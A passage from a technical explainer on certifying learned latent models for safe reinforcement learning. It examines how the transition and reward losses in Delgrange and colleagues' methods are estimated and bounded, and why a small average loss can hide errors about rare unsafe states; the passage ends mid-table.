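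This problem is easy to create by accident, because the usual way to calculate the probability of reaching a crash is to treat crashed states as permanent. Delgrange and colleagues do this when they define the value of a reachability property, but they average the loss over the original environment, where resets continue. Estimating the loss in the environment where crashes are permanent would give a number close to 0 for almost any model.

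In their 2021 paper, they also mention that if the environment is not ergodic, the guarantees hold only within bottom strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a group of states in which the agent can get from each state to every other, and it is a bottom component if the agent can never leave it. For a drone that ends up either wrecked or locked in a hangar for good, those two outcomes are the bottom components. The whole flight lies outside them, so the guarantees don't cover the part of the task where a shield could still prevent a crash. Each bottom component also has its own stationary distribution, and a single run samples only the distribution of the component where the drone ends up.

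### Which policy produced the data

Each policy produces its own distribution of states, and training a latent model can involve three different policies. In Delgrange et al.'s 2021 method, the transitions in the buffer come from the original policy, but the guarantees cover only the latent policy distilled from it.

The latent policy may visit different states from the original because it chooses its actions from the latent state alone. For example, if the original policy slows down on the ledge, the latent policy can do the same only by also slowing down on the ordinary ground that φ maps to the same latent state. Delgrange and colleagues compare the total rewards of the two policies over 30 episodes, but policies with similar rewards can still visit different states. If a policy visits the ledge once per hundred episodes on average, there is a 74% chance that 30 episodes include no visit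 to it.

The 2024 method of Delgrange and colleagues needs no original policy. It uses an exploring policy that usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise picks one at random. The buffer starts with transitions from purely random exploration, and successive versions of the exploring policy then add more. The finished latent policy, which no longer explores, may resemble few of the policies that generated the buffer's data.

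The mismatch can make the estimated loss too high or too low. An exploring policy that picks randomly between two actions 10% of the time takes the ledge on at least 5% of its visits to the fork. If the finished policy always takes the main road, the buffer gives a loss of about 0.0025 when the correct figure is 0. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. If most of the buffer comes from policies that took the ledge 1% of the time, but the finished policy always takes it, the buffer loss is about 0.0005, while the loss under the finished policy is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a hundred times as large.

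Jiang gives the condition under which a loss on old data is still informative. The loss under the new policy is at most C times the loss on the data, where C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the weight under the new policy to the weight in the data. In the ledge example, C is 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, and the bound is exact. If the new policy reaches a state that the buffer doesn't contain, C is infinite and there is no finite bound. A shield also changes these ratios, because it blocks some of the policy's actions.

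### Why the training loss is not the certified loss

Even with data from the right policy, the number that a training program minimises is usually not the L_P in the theorems.

One difference is deliberate oversampling. When Delgrange and colleagues drew transitions uniformly from the buffer in CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the latent space collapsed to only two states. They prevented this by prioritizing transitions from latent states that had come up less often, or transitions that the model handled badly. This helps the model learn, but the resulting average no longer weights states by how often any policy visits them. Prioritizing rare latent states also doesn't help with the ledge, because the program counts visits by latent state and the ledge shares a latent state with common ground. Prioritizing badly handled transitions could help, if the buffer contains some falls.

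The 2021 method also measures error differently. Total variation is hard to minimise directly from samples, so the method uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q), where p is the real probability of an outcome and q is the model's. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, because the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02, for example, means a distance of at most 0.1. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the KL version of the error does not necessarily deliver the theoretical guarantees, though they found it a good substitute in their experiments.

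One advantage of KL divergence here is that it is infinite if the model gives probability 0 to something that happens, so a single fall in the data would force the model to give falls a nonzero probability. But the model has only one set of probabilities for each latent state. If the buffer contains 99 visits to ordinary ground for every visit to the ledge, the best fit for their shared latent state is a 0.5% chance of a fall, which is hardly better than 0 on the ledge, where the real chance is 50%.

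The training objective also contains other terms, such as one for reconstructing the original state from the latent state. In the 2021 experiments, the transition term's weight started at 0 and increased gradually after the first 10,000 steps. A curve of the total training loss therefore mixes several quantities in changing proportions.

Jiang describes a further problem when φ is learned along with the model. Suppose a gust pushes the drone left or right with equal probability. A perfect model cannot predict which, so its average log loss is log 2, about 0.69. A poor model of a windless environment could have the same loss. The program can also reduce the loss by changing φ to merge "left" and "right" into one latent state, which makes the next state easier to predict without making the model more accurate. The transition loss in the theorems does not have this ambiguity, because it compares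 the model's distribution with the real one and is 0 for the perfect model.

In their 2025 paper, Delgrange and colleagues bring the training data closer to what the theory assumes by using only transitions from the current policy. They credit this choice for avoiding the conflict between the reward loss and the transition loss that Gelada and colleagues had reported when training from replay buffers. In their Atari experiments, they collect eight steps at a time from each of 128 copies of a game. Such short pieces resemble the stationary distribution only if the copies are at different points in their episodes.

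The safest way to obtain a certificate is to stop training, freeze φ and the latent model, run the finished latent policy in the environment, and calculate the loss from that run.

### New start states at deployment

Changing where episodes begin alters the stationary distribution and both kinds of visitation distribution, even if the policy stays the same. A uniform average is unaffected, and a buffer keeps its contents but becomes less representative. The stationary distribution of an ergodic environment does not depend on the first state, but it changes here because resets repeatedly return the agent to a start state, which makes the choice of start states part of the environment's dynamics.

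If one in ten deployed episodes in the example began on the ledge, and the rest began as before, the expected number of ledge visits per episode would rise from 0.01 to 0.109. The loss would rise almost elevenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.00545, with no change in the model or the policy.

Delgrange and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with an agent that has to cross a building while avoiding moving adversaries. They trained policies in single rooms, with the agent's entry position chosen uniformly, and then used a planner to link the rooms. In the full building, the positions of the adversaries when the agent enters a room depend on what happened in earlier rooms. They warn that in the worst case the loss in the training room and the loss in the building "might be completely unrelated".

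They prove a bound on the loss in the building that holds if each room has the same possible entry states there as in training. It multiplies the training loss by a factor that includes the largest ratio between the training and building entry probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, that power is about 13,800, and a room of 20 by 20 cells with moving adversaries has far more than 100 states.

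For a single task with resets, the factor can be much smaller. Suppose the probability of each start state changes by at most a factor of r in either direction, and everything after the start stays the same. Then the expected total error per episode grows by at most a factor of r, and the average episode length shrinks by at most a factor of r, so the stationary loss grows by at most a factor of r², or 1.21 for r = 1.1. But if deployment introduces a start state that never occurred in testing, r is infinite, and the old loss doesn't bound the new one.

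## Estimating the losses from a run of the policy

To certify a frozen latent model, an engineer runs the latent policy and measures how well the model predicts what happens. The reward loss is easy to estimate, because each step produces a reward to compare with the model's. The transition loss is harder to estimate, because it compares two distributions over next states and each step produces only one next state. If the agent collides after taking the main road, the engineer learns that a collision was possible, but not that its probability was 5%.

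In a small environment, the agent would return to the main road many times and the engineer could count the collisions, but in a continuous environment the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Counting by latent state doesn't solve the problem, because it would mix the risks of all the real states that φ has merged, such as the ledge and the ordinary ground.

A simulator that can restart from any state would allow repeated draws of the next state, but the engineer would need enough draws at every sampled state and action. Delgrange and colleagues rejected this approach for that reason in their 2021 paper. Gelada and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state can lead to only one next state.

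### An estimate from single next states

Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate a larger quantity, for which single next states are enough. At each step, they take the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually came next and subtract it from 1. The estimate is the average over T steps:

L̂_P = (1/T) Σ [1 − P̄(φ(sₜ₊₁) | φ(sₜ), aₜ)]

A step contributes 0.1 if the model gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, and 1 if the model had ruled the outcome out.

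To see what this average converges to, fix a state and action. Let p(z) be the real probability that the next latent state is z, and let q(z) be the model's. The total variation distance is

½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)| = 1 − Σ min(p(z), q(z)),

because |p − q| equals p + q minus twice the smaller of the two, and p and q each sum to 1. The outcome z occurs with probability p(z) and then contributes 1 − q(z), so the expected contribution is

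1 − Σ p(z) q(z).

Neither probability exceeds 1, so their product is at most the smaller of them. The second expression is therefore at least as large as the first. Averaging over the states and actions that the policy visits gives L_P ≤ U_P, where U_P is the long-run value of the estimate.

The excess has an exact form too. Since p·q is the smaller probability times the larger,

excess = Σ min(p, q) · (1 − max(p, q)).

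It is 0 when either distribution gives one outcome probability 1, or when the two have no outcome in common. In a deterministic environment the estimate therefore targets the true loss, even if the model is random.

### How many steps it takes

Each step contributes a number between 0 and 1. For T independent numbers of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality says that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Tε²). Delgrange and colleagues apply it to the transition loss and the reward loss together, which doubles the probability of an error. (They scale rewards to lie between −½ and ½, so the reward error also lies between 0 and 1.) Setting 4·exp(−2Tε²) equal to δ gives

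T ≥ log(4/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, as in their experiments, T is 33,424 steps. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies T by a hundred, while making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 steps.

The number of states does not appear in the formula because the engineer is estimating a single average. Likewise, an opinion poll needs the same number of respondents in a large country as in a small one. The sample size would depend on the number of states if the engineer estimated every transition probability separately.

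But an error of ε in the loss becomes an error of γε/(1 − γ) in the average value bound. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.99, so even a measured loss of 0 would leave almost the whole range of a probability open. In Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, the authors give the sample size for an error of at most ε in the value bound itself:

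T ≥ γ² log(1/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

This formula covers only the transition loss, and only the risk of underestimating it. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives 147 million steps.

### Randomness counts as error

Suppose the model describes a fair coin exactly, so the true loss is 0. The model gives each side a probability of 0.5, so every toss still contributes 0.5 to the estimate. For a fair die, each roll contributes 5/6, and the contribution approaches 1 as the number of equally likely outcomes grows.

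On the main road in the running example, the model is exactly right, but the expected contribution is still 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.095. The agent spends 0.099 of its time there, which adds 0.0094 to the average. The ledge adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which equals its true loss because the model is certain that nobody falls. The expected value of the estimate is therefore 0.0099, about twenty times the true loss of 0.0005, and 95% of it comes from the main road, where the model has no error.

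Correcting the model's mistake would not change the estimate's target of 0.0099. Suppose φ gave the ledge its own latent state and the model gave a fall from it the correct probability, 0.5. The true loss would drop to 0, but each step on the ledge would still contribute 0.5 to the estimate.

The estimate can fall when the model gets worse. Suppose the model ignored collisions and predicted a safe outcome on the main road every time. The expected contribution there would fall from 0.095 to 0.05, and the total from 0.0099 to about 0.0055, while the true loss would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0055. This happens because the expected contribution is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely outcome. An engineer who picks the model with the lowest estimate may therefore choose one that leaves out rare accidents. Delgrange and colleagues chose among their 2021 models using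 both this estimate and the policy's performance.

The same run can also give a lower limit on the true loss. If the model were right, the expected contribution of a step would be 1 − Σ q(z)², which the engineer can calculate from the model alone. The actual and predicted averages differ by at most the true loss, because their difference comes from averaging the same function, q, which lies between 0 and 1, under the real distribution and under the model's. In the example, the model predicts an average of 0.0094 and the actual average is 0.0099, so the true loss is at least 0.0005, apart from sampling error. The lower limit can be 0 even when the model is wrong. For example, if the model predicts a fair coin and the real coin always lands heads, both averages are 0.5, but the true loss is 0.5.

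### Steps of a run are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples, but each state in a run depends on the one before. The proof in the 2021 paper treats the transitions as independent draws from the stationary distribution ξ "in the limit". If the process is aperiodic, the distribution of a state late in a long run is close to ξ, but that state is still not independent of its neighbours.

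The difference can be large. Suppose a drone flies in weather that is either calm or windy and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing at each step. The quantity being estimated averages 0 in calm weather and 0.4 in wind, so its long-run average is 0.2. A run of 33,424 steps has a 72% chance of seeing only one kind of weather, in which case the estimate will be near 0 or 0.4, an error of about 0.2. Under the formula for independent samples, the chance of an error above even 0.01 is at most 0.5%.

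A valid bound for a Markov chain has to include how quickly the chain forgets its past. Let d(k) be the largest total variation distance, over all starting states, between ξ and the distribution of the state k steps later. Suppose the engineer waits k steps, records one transition, waits another k steps, and continues until there are m transitions. Each recorded transition can be matched with a fresh independent draw from ξ in such a way that the two differ with probability at most d(k). The chance that any of the m pairs differ is at most m·d(k), and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the independent draws. Therefore

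Pr(|L̂_P − U_P| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²) + m·d(k).

The last term accounts for the dependence between samples. The mixing time is the number of steps after which d(k) is at most ¼, and each further mixing time at least halves the upper bound on d(k). If the mixing time is 100 steps, ε = 0.01, and a total error probability of 0.005 is split equally between the two terms, the first term requires m = 33,424 samples. The second requires d(k) below about 7 in 100 million, which takes 24 mixing times, or 2,400 steps between samples. The total is about 80 million steps. Sharper inequalities use every step of the run and avoid the factor of 24, but the number of steps they require still grows with the mixing time, which is unknown if the environment is unknown.

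Tasks with resets allow a simpler method, because episodes are independent as long as their start states are. If all episodes have the same length, the engineer can pick a step number at random before each episode and record only the transition at that step. Every recorded transition is then an exact draw from ξ. In the running example, this takes 33,424 episodes, or 334,240 steps. The thinning bound would be useless there, because every episode lasts ten steps and d(k) never falls below 0.9.

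When episodes vary in length, picking a random step from each one gives too much weight to short episodes. With a time limit of H steps, the engineer can instead pick a random number from 0 to H − 1 and discard the episode if it ends before that step.

For environments that are not divided this way, Delgrange and colleagues cite algorithms by Lovász and Winkler (1995) and by Propp and Wilson (1998) that draw exact samples from the stationary distribution of a chain with unknown transition probabilities. These algorithms were designed for chains with finitely many states, and their running time depends on how long the chain takes to travel among them, so they are poorly suited to an agent whose states are images from a video game.

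### Fresh data for the test

The sample-size formula also assumes that the engineer fixed the model before collecting the test data. A model fitted to the same data can match chance patterns in the sample. For example, if the engineer sets the latent probabilities by counting transitions, and a latent state and action occur together only once, the fitted model gives a probability of 1 to the outcome that followed. That step then contributes 0 to the estimate. If two outcomes are in fact equally likely, such a step would contribute 0.5 on average in fresh data.

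This is likely to happen in practice. Delgrange and colleagues have used a latent model with 16,384 states and three actions, which has 49,152 state-action pairs. A run of 33,424 steps cannot visit them all. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a model learned from stored experience is sure to be accurate only on average over that experience.

Choosing among finished models is much less of a problem. If the engineer tests M models on the same fresh run and keeps one, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most M times larger, so the required sample size becomes log(4M/δ)/(2ε²). With 500 candidates, such as 100 saved versions from each of five training runs, this is about 64,500 steps, less than twice the number for one model. The engineer can also choose first and then test the chosen model on a new run.

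### The reset frequency and the stopping rule

The start-state bound also divides by ξ(reset), the reset state's share of the agent's time. Delgrange and colleagues estimate this share by counting resets and dividing by the number of steps. An overestimate would make the bound too small, so they need a lower limit on ξ(reset) and an upper limit on L_P. For independent samples, log(2/δ)/(2e²) steps are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that both

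L_P < L̂_P + e and ξ(reset) > ξ̂ − e,

where ξ̂ is the estimated share. The bound is then at most

(L̂_P + e) / ((ξ̂ − e)(1 − γ)).

The authors want to report the simpler expression L̂_P / (ξ̂(1 − γ)) + ε. Requiring the first expression to be no larger than the second gives the largest e that they can allow:

e = ε(1 − γ) ξ̂² / (L̂_P + ξ̂(1 + ε(1 − γ))).

Putting this into the sample size gives their rule:

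T ≥ log(2/δ) · (L̂_P + ξ̂(1 + ε(1 − γ)))² / (2ε²(1 − γ)² ξ̂⁴).

An earlier version of the study, from 2024, has a different formula, but the algebra supports this one.

The right-hand side contains the estimates, so nobody can calculate T in advance. The program updates the estimates during the run and stops once it has enough steps. It provably stops with probability 1, but the number of steps can be enormous because of the fourth power of ξ̂. In the running example, with L̂_P = 0.0099, ξ̂ = 0.1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires 22 billion steps. The resulting bound on the error in the agent's probability of failure is about 9.9, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

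Checking the rule repeatedly also creates a statistical problem. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, but here a lucky streak of low losses makes the program stop sooner. One remedy is to allow the j-th check an error probability of only δ/(j(j + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to at most δ however many checks there are.

An engineer who only wants the error for whole episodes can estimate the expected total error per episode, which bounds the gap in the failure probability. This avoids both the division and the stopping rule. Adding up the contributions 1 − q in each episode and averaging the totals gives an estimate that errs on the high side. If no episode is longer than H steps, the totals lie between 0 and H, and H² log(1/δ)/(2ε²) episodes are enough. With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.5 million episodes, or at most 15 million steps. The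 average total would be about 0.099, so the bound would be about 0.11, which is informative but still far above the true gap of 0.005.

### Losses measured on control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested their 2021 method, VAE-MDP, on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging a pendulum upwards (Acrobot and Pendulum) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). For each task, they trained five models from different random seeds. The latent models had between 512 and 65,536 states. The reward losses were low, and the distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, but most of the transition losses were between 1/5 and 3/5.

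The paper says that these losses are upper limits on the average difference in values between the environment and the model. This omits the factor γ/(1 − γ) from the paper's bound, and that factor exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5. With it, a loss of 1/5 gives a bound below 1 only if γ is below 0.83, and a loss of 3/5 only if γ is below 0.625. Discount factors this low are unsuitable for most safety questions, because even with γ = 0.83, an event ten steps away counts for only 0.16 times its probability.

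*Wasserstein Auto-Encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) presents the next version of the method. It also distils an existing policy, but its training objective contains the transition loss itself instead of the KL substitute. During training, the program measures this loss under the original policy. Another term pulls the latent model's stationary distribution towards that of the original policy. The final losses in the paper are for the distilled policy.

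The new version also changes how the model predicts next states. Each latent state is a string of bits, which the 2021 model predicted independently. The 2023 model predicts them one after another, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. The paper shows why this matters with an example in which the next state is the goal with probability ½ and unsafe otherwise. Independent bits give each label the right probability, but they also put probability ¼ on a state that is both the goal and unsafe, and ¼ on a state that is neither.

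Training was up to ten times faster, and when the distilled policies performed similarly, the losses were close to or better than those of VAE-MDPs. Delgrange and colleagues then used the latent model to calculate the discounted probability that the agent fails before an episode ends. Failing means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum. The table shows their results for γ = 0.99 and the bound that each loss gives on the average value gap.

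| Task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Bound on the average gap | Failure value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

None of these bounds is informative about a failure probability, since all of them are above 1. At γ = 0.99, the loss would have to be below 0.0101 to bring the bound below 1, and the lowest loss, for LunarLander, is thirteen times larger. The tighter bound for whole episodes, the loss times the average episode length, doesn't help either, because with LunarLander's loss it is below 1 only when that average is seven steps or fewer.

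When the environment is deterministic, the estimates equal the true losses apart from sampling error, however random the model is. In the standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, the physics is deterministic and only the start is random, so the estimates should equal the true losses, apart from the effects of resets and sampling error. The 2021 paper suggests that true losses are often much smaller than the estimates, because the estimate is sensitive to randomness in the model, but this should not be the case for these four tasks.

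A plausible cause is that the latent states are coarse. Suppose a cart moves at a steady speed and takes five steps to cross a region that φ treats as one latent state. Whether the cart leaves at the next step depends on its position within the region, which the latent state does not record. The model can do no better than give leaving a probability of 0.2 at every step. The cart stays on the first four steps, where the error is 0.2, and leaves on the fifth, where the error is 0.8. The average error is 0.32, well within the range of the published losses.

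This error has little effect on the model's predictions. The cart takes five steps to cross in reality and five on average in the model. If an event occurs as soon as the cart leaves, its discounted value at entry is 0.951 in reality and 0.952 in the model, with γ = 0.99. The bound on this difference for a loss of 0.32 is 31.7. A large transition loss is therefore compatible with accurate values. The large losses above leave the failure values in the table without a guarantee, but they are not evidence that those values are wrong.

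### Predicted and observed success in the rooms

The experiments by Delgrange and colleagues with an agent that crosses a building room by room allow a more direct test, because they compare the model's predictions with what happened in the environment. One environment is a grid world with nine rooms of 20 by 20 cells and 11 adversaries, some of which patrol along walls, chase the agent or move at random. The other is an eight-room map in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen image and a few numbers such as its speed and health.

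Four latent policies were trained for each environment, one for each direction in which the agent might leave a room. The planner that linked the rooms chose among these policies using success probabilities from the latent models. The same policies were tested without retraining in larger or more crowded versions of the environments.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the estimated transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom. At γ = 0.99, the average value bounds are therefore between 48 and 77 in the grid world and between 32 and 48 in Doom. The start-state bounds are larger because they also divide by the reset frequency. These figures are for single rooms and do not account for the planner changing where the agent enters. Unlike the physics of CartPole, the adversaries move partly at random, so some of the measured loss is probably randomness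 that the model describes correctly, but the estimates do not measure how much.

The next table compares the predictions with the outcomes. The two values can be compared directly because both are discounted with γ = 0.99. The success rate is undiscounted.

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
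| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 0.78 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions are close to the observed values, and each is within the reported spread. This holds even with 20 adversaries, although the policies were trained with 8.

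The grid results are much worse. The predicted value is nearly twice the observed one in the first row and more than twenty times as large in every other row. The paper calls the predictions "consistent with the observed ones" because they lie between the discounted value and the undiscounted success rate. This is a weak test, since almost any prediction would fall between 0.010 and 0.70. In all five rows, the model also predicts more success than the agent achieves, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

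Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how long the agent takes to succeed. In the second row, the agent succeeds in 70% of runs but has a discounted value of only 0.010, as it would if every success took about 420 steps. In the 2024 version of the study by Delgrange and colleagues, the agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, so extra lives allow longer runs. If the target is only about 50 steps away in the model, a 70% success rate would give roughly the predicted value of 0.434. The model may therefore be better at predicting whether the agent arrives than when it does, but the published figures include no undiscounted prediction, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from each.

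The paper argues that the lower losses in Doom indicated a better model and that the closer predictions confirm this. The two results agree, but they cover only two environments, and the losses overlap, with both at 0.48 for the downward direction. The estimates also include different amounts of harmless randomness in the two environments, so they don't reliably rank models across tasks.

The engineer can estimate the failure rate of the policy that was actually run with much less effort by counting failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent episodes are enough to estimate the undiscounted rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, without any latent model. A model is useful for estimating what counting cannot, such as the risk of an action that the policy hardly ever takes.

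## Why a small average error says little about rare unsafe states

A small local loss is weakest as evidence about exactly these rarely taken actions. The argument is short:

1. The local loss is a weighted average of the model's one-step errors.
2. The weight of a state and action is the share of time that the policy spends on it.
3. A competent policy spends little time on dangerous states and actions.
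4. The model can therefore be completely wrong about them while the loss stays small.

Statements 1 and 2 follow from the definition of the loss if the average is taken over the policy's own stationary distribution. The claim that a competent policy stays away from unsafe states is about how policies behave, so it needs support.

Part of it can be proved. Take all the states in which the next step brings a failure with probability at least p. An episode fails at most once, so the average number of failures per episode is just the failure rate, f. Every step in one of these states adds at least p to that average, so the policy spends at most f/p steps per episode there. If episodes last N steps on average, the share of time is at most

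f / (pN).

In the example, f is 0.0545 and N is 10, so states with at least a 50% chance of failure can take up at most 1.09% of the agent's time. The ledge takes up 0.1%. Better policies produce less data about the states where they would fail. For a policy that fails once in a thousand episodes of 100 steps, the limit is 0.002%, or one step in 50,000.

A competent policy can spend a lot of time near danger if it acts correctly there. The drone that learned the shortest route through the windy grid flew right beside the buildings. It was often in those cells but rarely turned into a wall. Rare actions, like rare states, have little effect on the loss, so the loss could be small even if the model predicted that a drone turning into a wall would pass straight through the building.

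Training also narrows the range of transitions an agent experiences. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how agents try different actions at first, then settle on one policy and repeat the same transitions.

### How much can be wrong

Markov's inequality, which limits the time spent in states with a large value gap, also applies to one-step errors and makes the argument exact. If w is the total weight of the states and actions where the error is at least η, then

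w ≤ L/η.

No better limit is possible if L is all we know. A model with an error of η on a region of weight L/η, and no error anywhere else, has a loss of L. The model in the example is of this kind, since the ledge's share is 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the worst case is η = 1, where the model may be entirely wrong on any region with a weight of at most L.

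| Transition loss | Time with an error of 1 | Time with an error of at least 0.5 | Time with an error of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | up to 0.05% | up to 0.1% | up to 0.5% |
| 0.01 | up to 1% | up to 2% | up to 10% |
| 0.131 | up to 13.1% | up to 26.2% | no limit |

The last row is the estimate for LunarLander, the lowest among the published control tasks with a discount factor of 0.99. The true loss may be smaller, because the estimate counts some harmless randomness as error. But if the loss were as large as the estimate, the model could be wrong about everything that happens in an eighth of the lander's time, which is enough to include every dangerous landing.

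The middle row matters even for an excellent model, because Delgrange and colleagues used 0.01 as the sampling tolerance ε in their experiments. The ledge contributes 0.0005 to the loss in total, a twentieth of that tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0005 would take about 13.4 million independent steps instead of 33,424.

The shorter run does contain the evidence, though. In 33,424 steps, the agent reaches the ledge about 33 times and falls about 17 times, and the model gives each fall a probability of 0. An engineer who listed the observed outcomes with the lowest predicted probabilities would find the mistake immediately, but averaging hides it among the ordinary collisions on the main road.

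### Regions the run never reached

Listing surprising outcomes works only if the agent goes to the ledge. Suppose the policy goes there once in 10,000 episodes on average. A run of 33,424 steps has about 3,342 episodes, and there is a 72% chance that none of them includes the ledge. If none does, the model's predictions there have no effect on the estimated loss.

If no sample visits an unsafe state, that limits how common such states can be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has occurred in none of n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

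The 3 comes from a short calculation. If an event has probability p, the chance of n independent trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that the data leave plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution for any confidence level 1 − α:

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, this limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 30, the exact limit is 9.5% and 3/n gives 10%. After 3,342 episodes without a visit to the ledge, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy visits it in fewer than one episode in 1,100.

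The trials must be independent, so an engineer should count episodes rather than steps. The engineer must also choose the region before the run, because applying the rule afterward to "everywhere the agent didn't go" would give a meaningless answer. In a continuous environment, those unvisited states can include nearly every state the agent will ever visit.

The rule limits how often this policy enters the region, but provides no evidence about whether the model is accurate there. This matters once someone uses the model to choose a different policy.

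### A model that is right only on the usual path

An abstraction can have a loss of 0 and still lack information that the task requires. Suau and colleagues give an example in which an agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start of a maze, but can remember it. The agent has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step.

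After some training, the agent takes one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. From then on its location reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. An abstraction that keeps only the location after the first step predicts every reward and move correctly under this policy, so both of its local losses are 0 from there on. But if something pushes the agent onto the purple path after a green signal, the abstraction predicts a reward of 1 at the purple goal, where the agent receives a reward of -1.

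Suau and colleagues tested whether real agents learn to rely on location in this way. They trained agents in the ordinary maze, then added a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Average returns over ten trials fell because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal, even though every position the ice pushed them into was also reachable in the original maze. Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such detours out-of-trajectory generalization. They cite earlier studies in which agents had relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions instead of the real state, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of the same problem. This evidence concerns the agents' policies, not the measured losses of latent models, but the mechanism is the same because φ can discard whatever the usual path makes redundant.

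In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues give an example of an agent planning with such a model. In their invented environment, one action in the starting region leads through another region to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. A different action leads to a region where every reward is negative. The policy that collects the data hardly ever takes that action, so the bad region has almost no effect on the losses, and the model can predict anything there. It predicts a reward of 20. The best policy according to the model therefore always goes straight to the bad region and does worse than the policy it replaced.

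The reward loss might reflect very little of this. Suppose the old policy spends one step in 100,000 in the bad region, where the real reward is −1. The error there is 21, but it adds only 0.00021 to the reward loss.

A planner looks for the highest predicted value, and a prediction can be high because the state is good or because the model overestimates it. The planner therefore tends to choose states that the model overestimates. The latent model of the fork has the same problem, since it predicts that an agent that always takes the ledge will never fail, while the real failure rate is 50%.

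### Merging two states

An action can also be rare in a fairly common state. In another example from *Deep SPI*, the agent moves from the start to state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and to state s₃ with probability ε, where ε is less than ¼. φ maps both to the same latent state. The old policy nearly always takes action a₁ there. As long as it does, the two states have almost the same value, so merging them is reasonable for this policy.

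Action a₂ earns 2 in s₂ but costs 2/ε in s₃. A policy on latent states cannot tell the two apart, so it has to take a₂ in both or in neither. If it always takes a₂, these rewards average

(1 − ε) · 2 − ε · (2/ε) = −2ε.

The merger was harmless under the old policy but is harmful under the new one. With ε = 0.2, the agent gains 2 in four cases out of five and loses 10 in the fifth, for an average of −0.4. Suppose the old policy took a₂ once in a thousand visits and the model predicted a reward of 2 for it. The error in s₃ is then 12, but it adds only 0.2 × 0.001 × 12 = 0.0024 to the average reward error per visit.

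Delgrange and colleagues suggest that an agent might switch to a₂ after finding the reward of 2 through exploration. Whether it does depends on how much it has explored. An agent that has tried a₂ many times would see that its average reward is negative and avoid it. But after only five tries, there is a one in three chance that the agent has never reached s₃. Separate latent states would solve the problem, but data from the old policy give almost no reason to create them.

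The authors built a small maze of this kind. A hazardous cell sends the agent to a top corridor with probability 0.8 and to a bottom corridor with probability 0.2. Each corridor has five cells, and each move to the right gives a reward of 1. In the last cell the agent can also move up, for a reward of about 5.3 in the top corridor or about −47 in the bottom one (with γ = 0.99). The agent sees only an image of the maze and has to learn φ from it, with at most 256 latent states.

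They compared PPO, a standard training algorithm, with their own, DeepSPI. DeepSPI adds the transition and reward losses to PPO's objective and limits how far each update can move the policy. The table gives the discounted return of each possible behaviour.

| Behaviour in the last cell | Return | Median outcome over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
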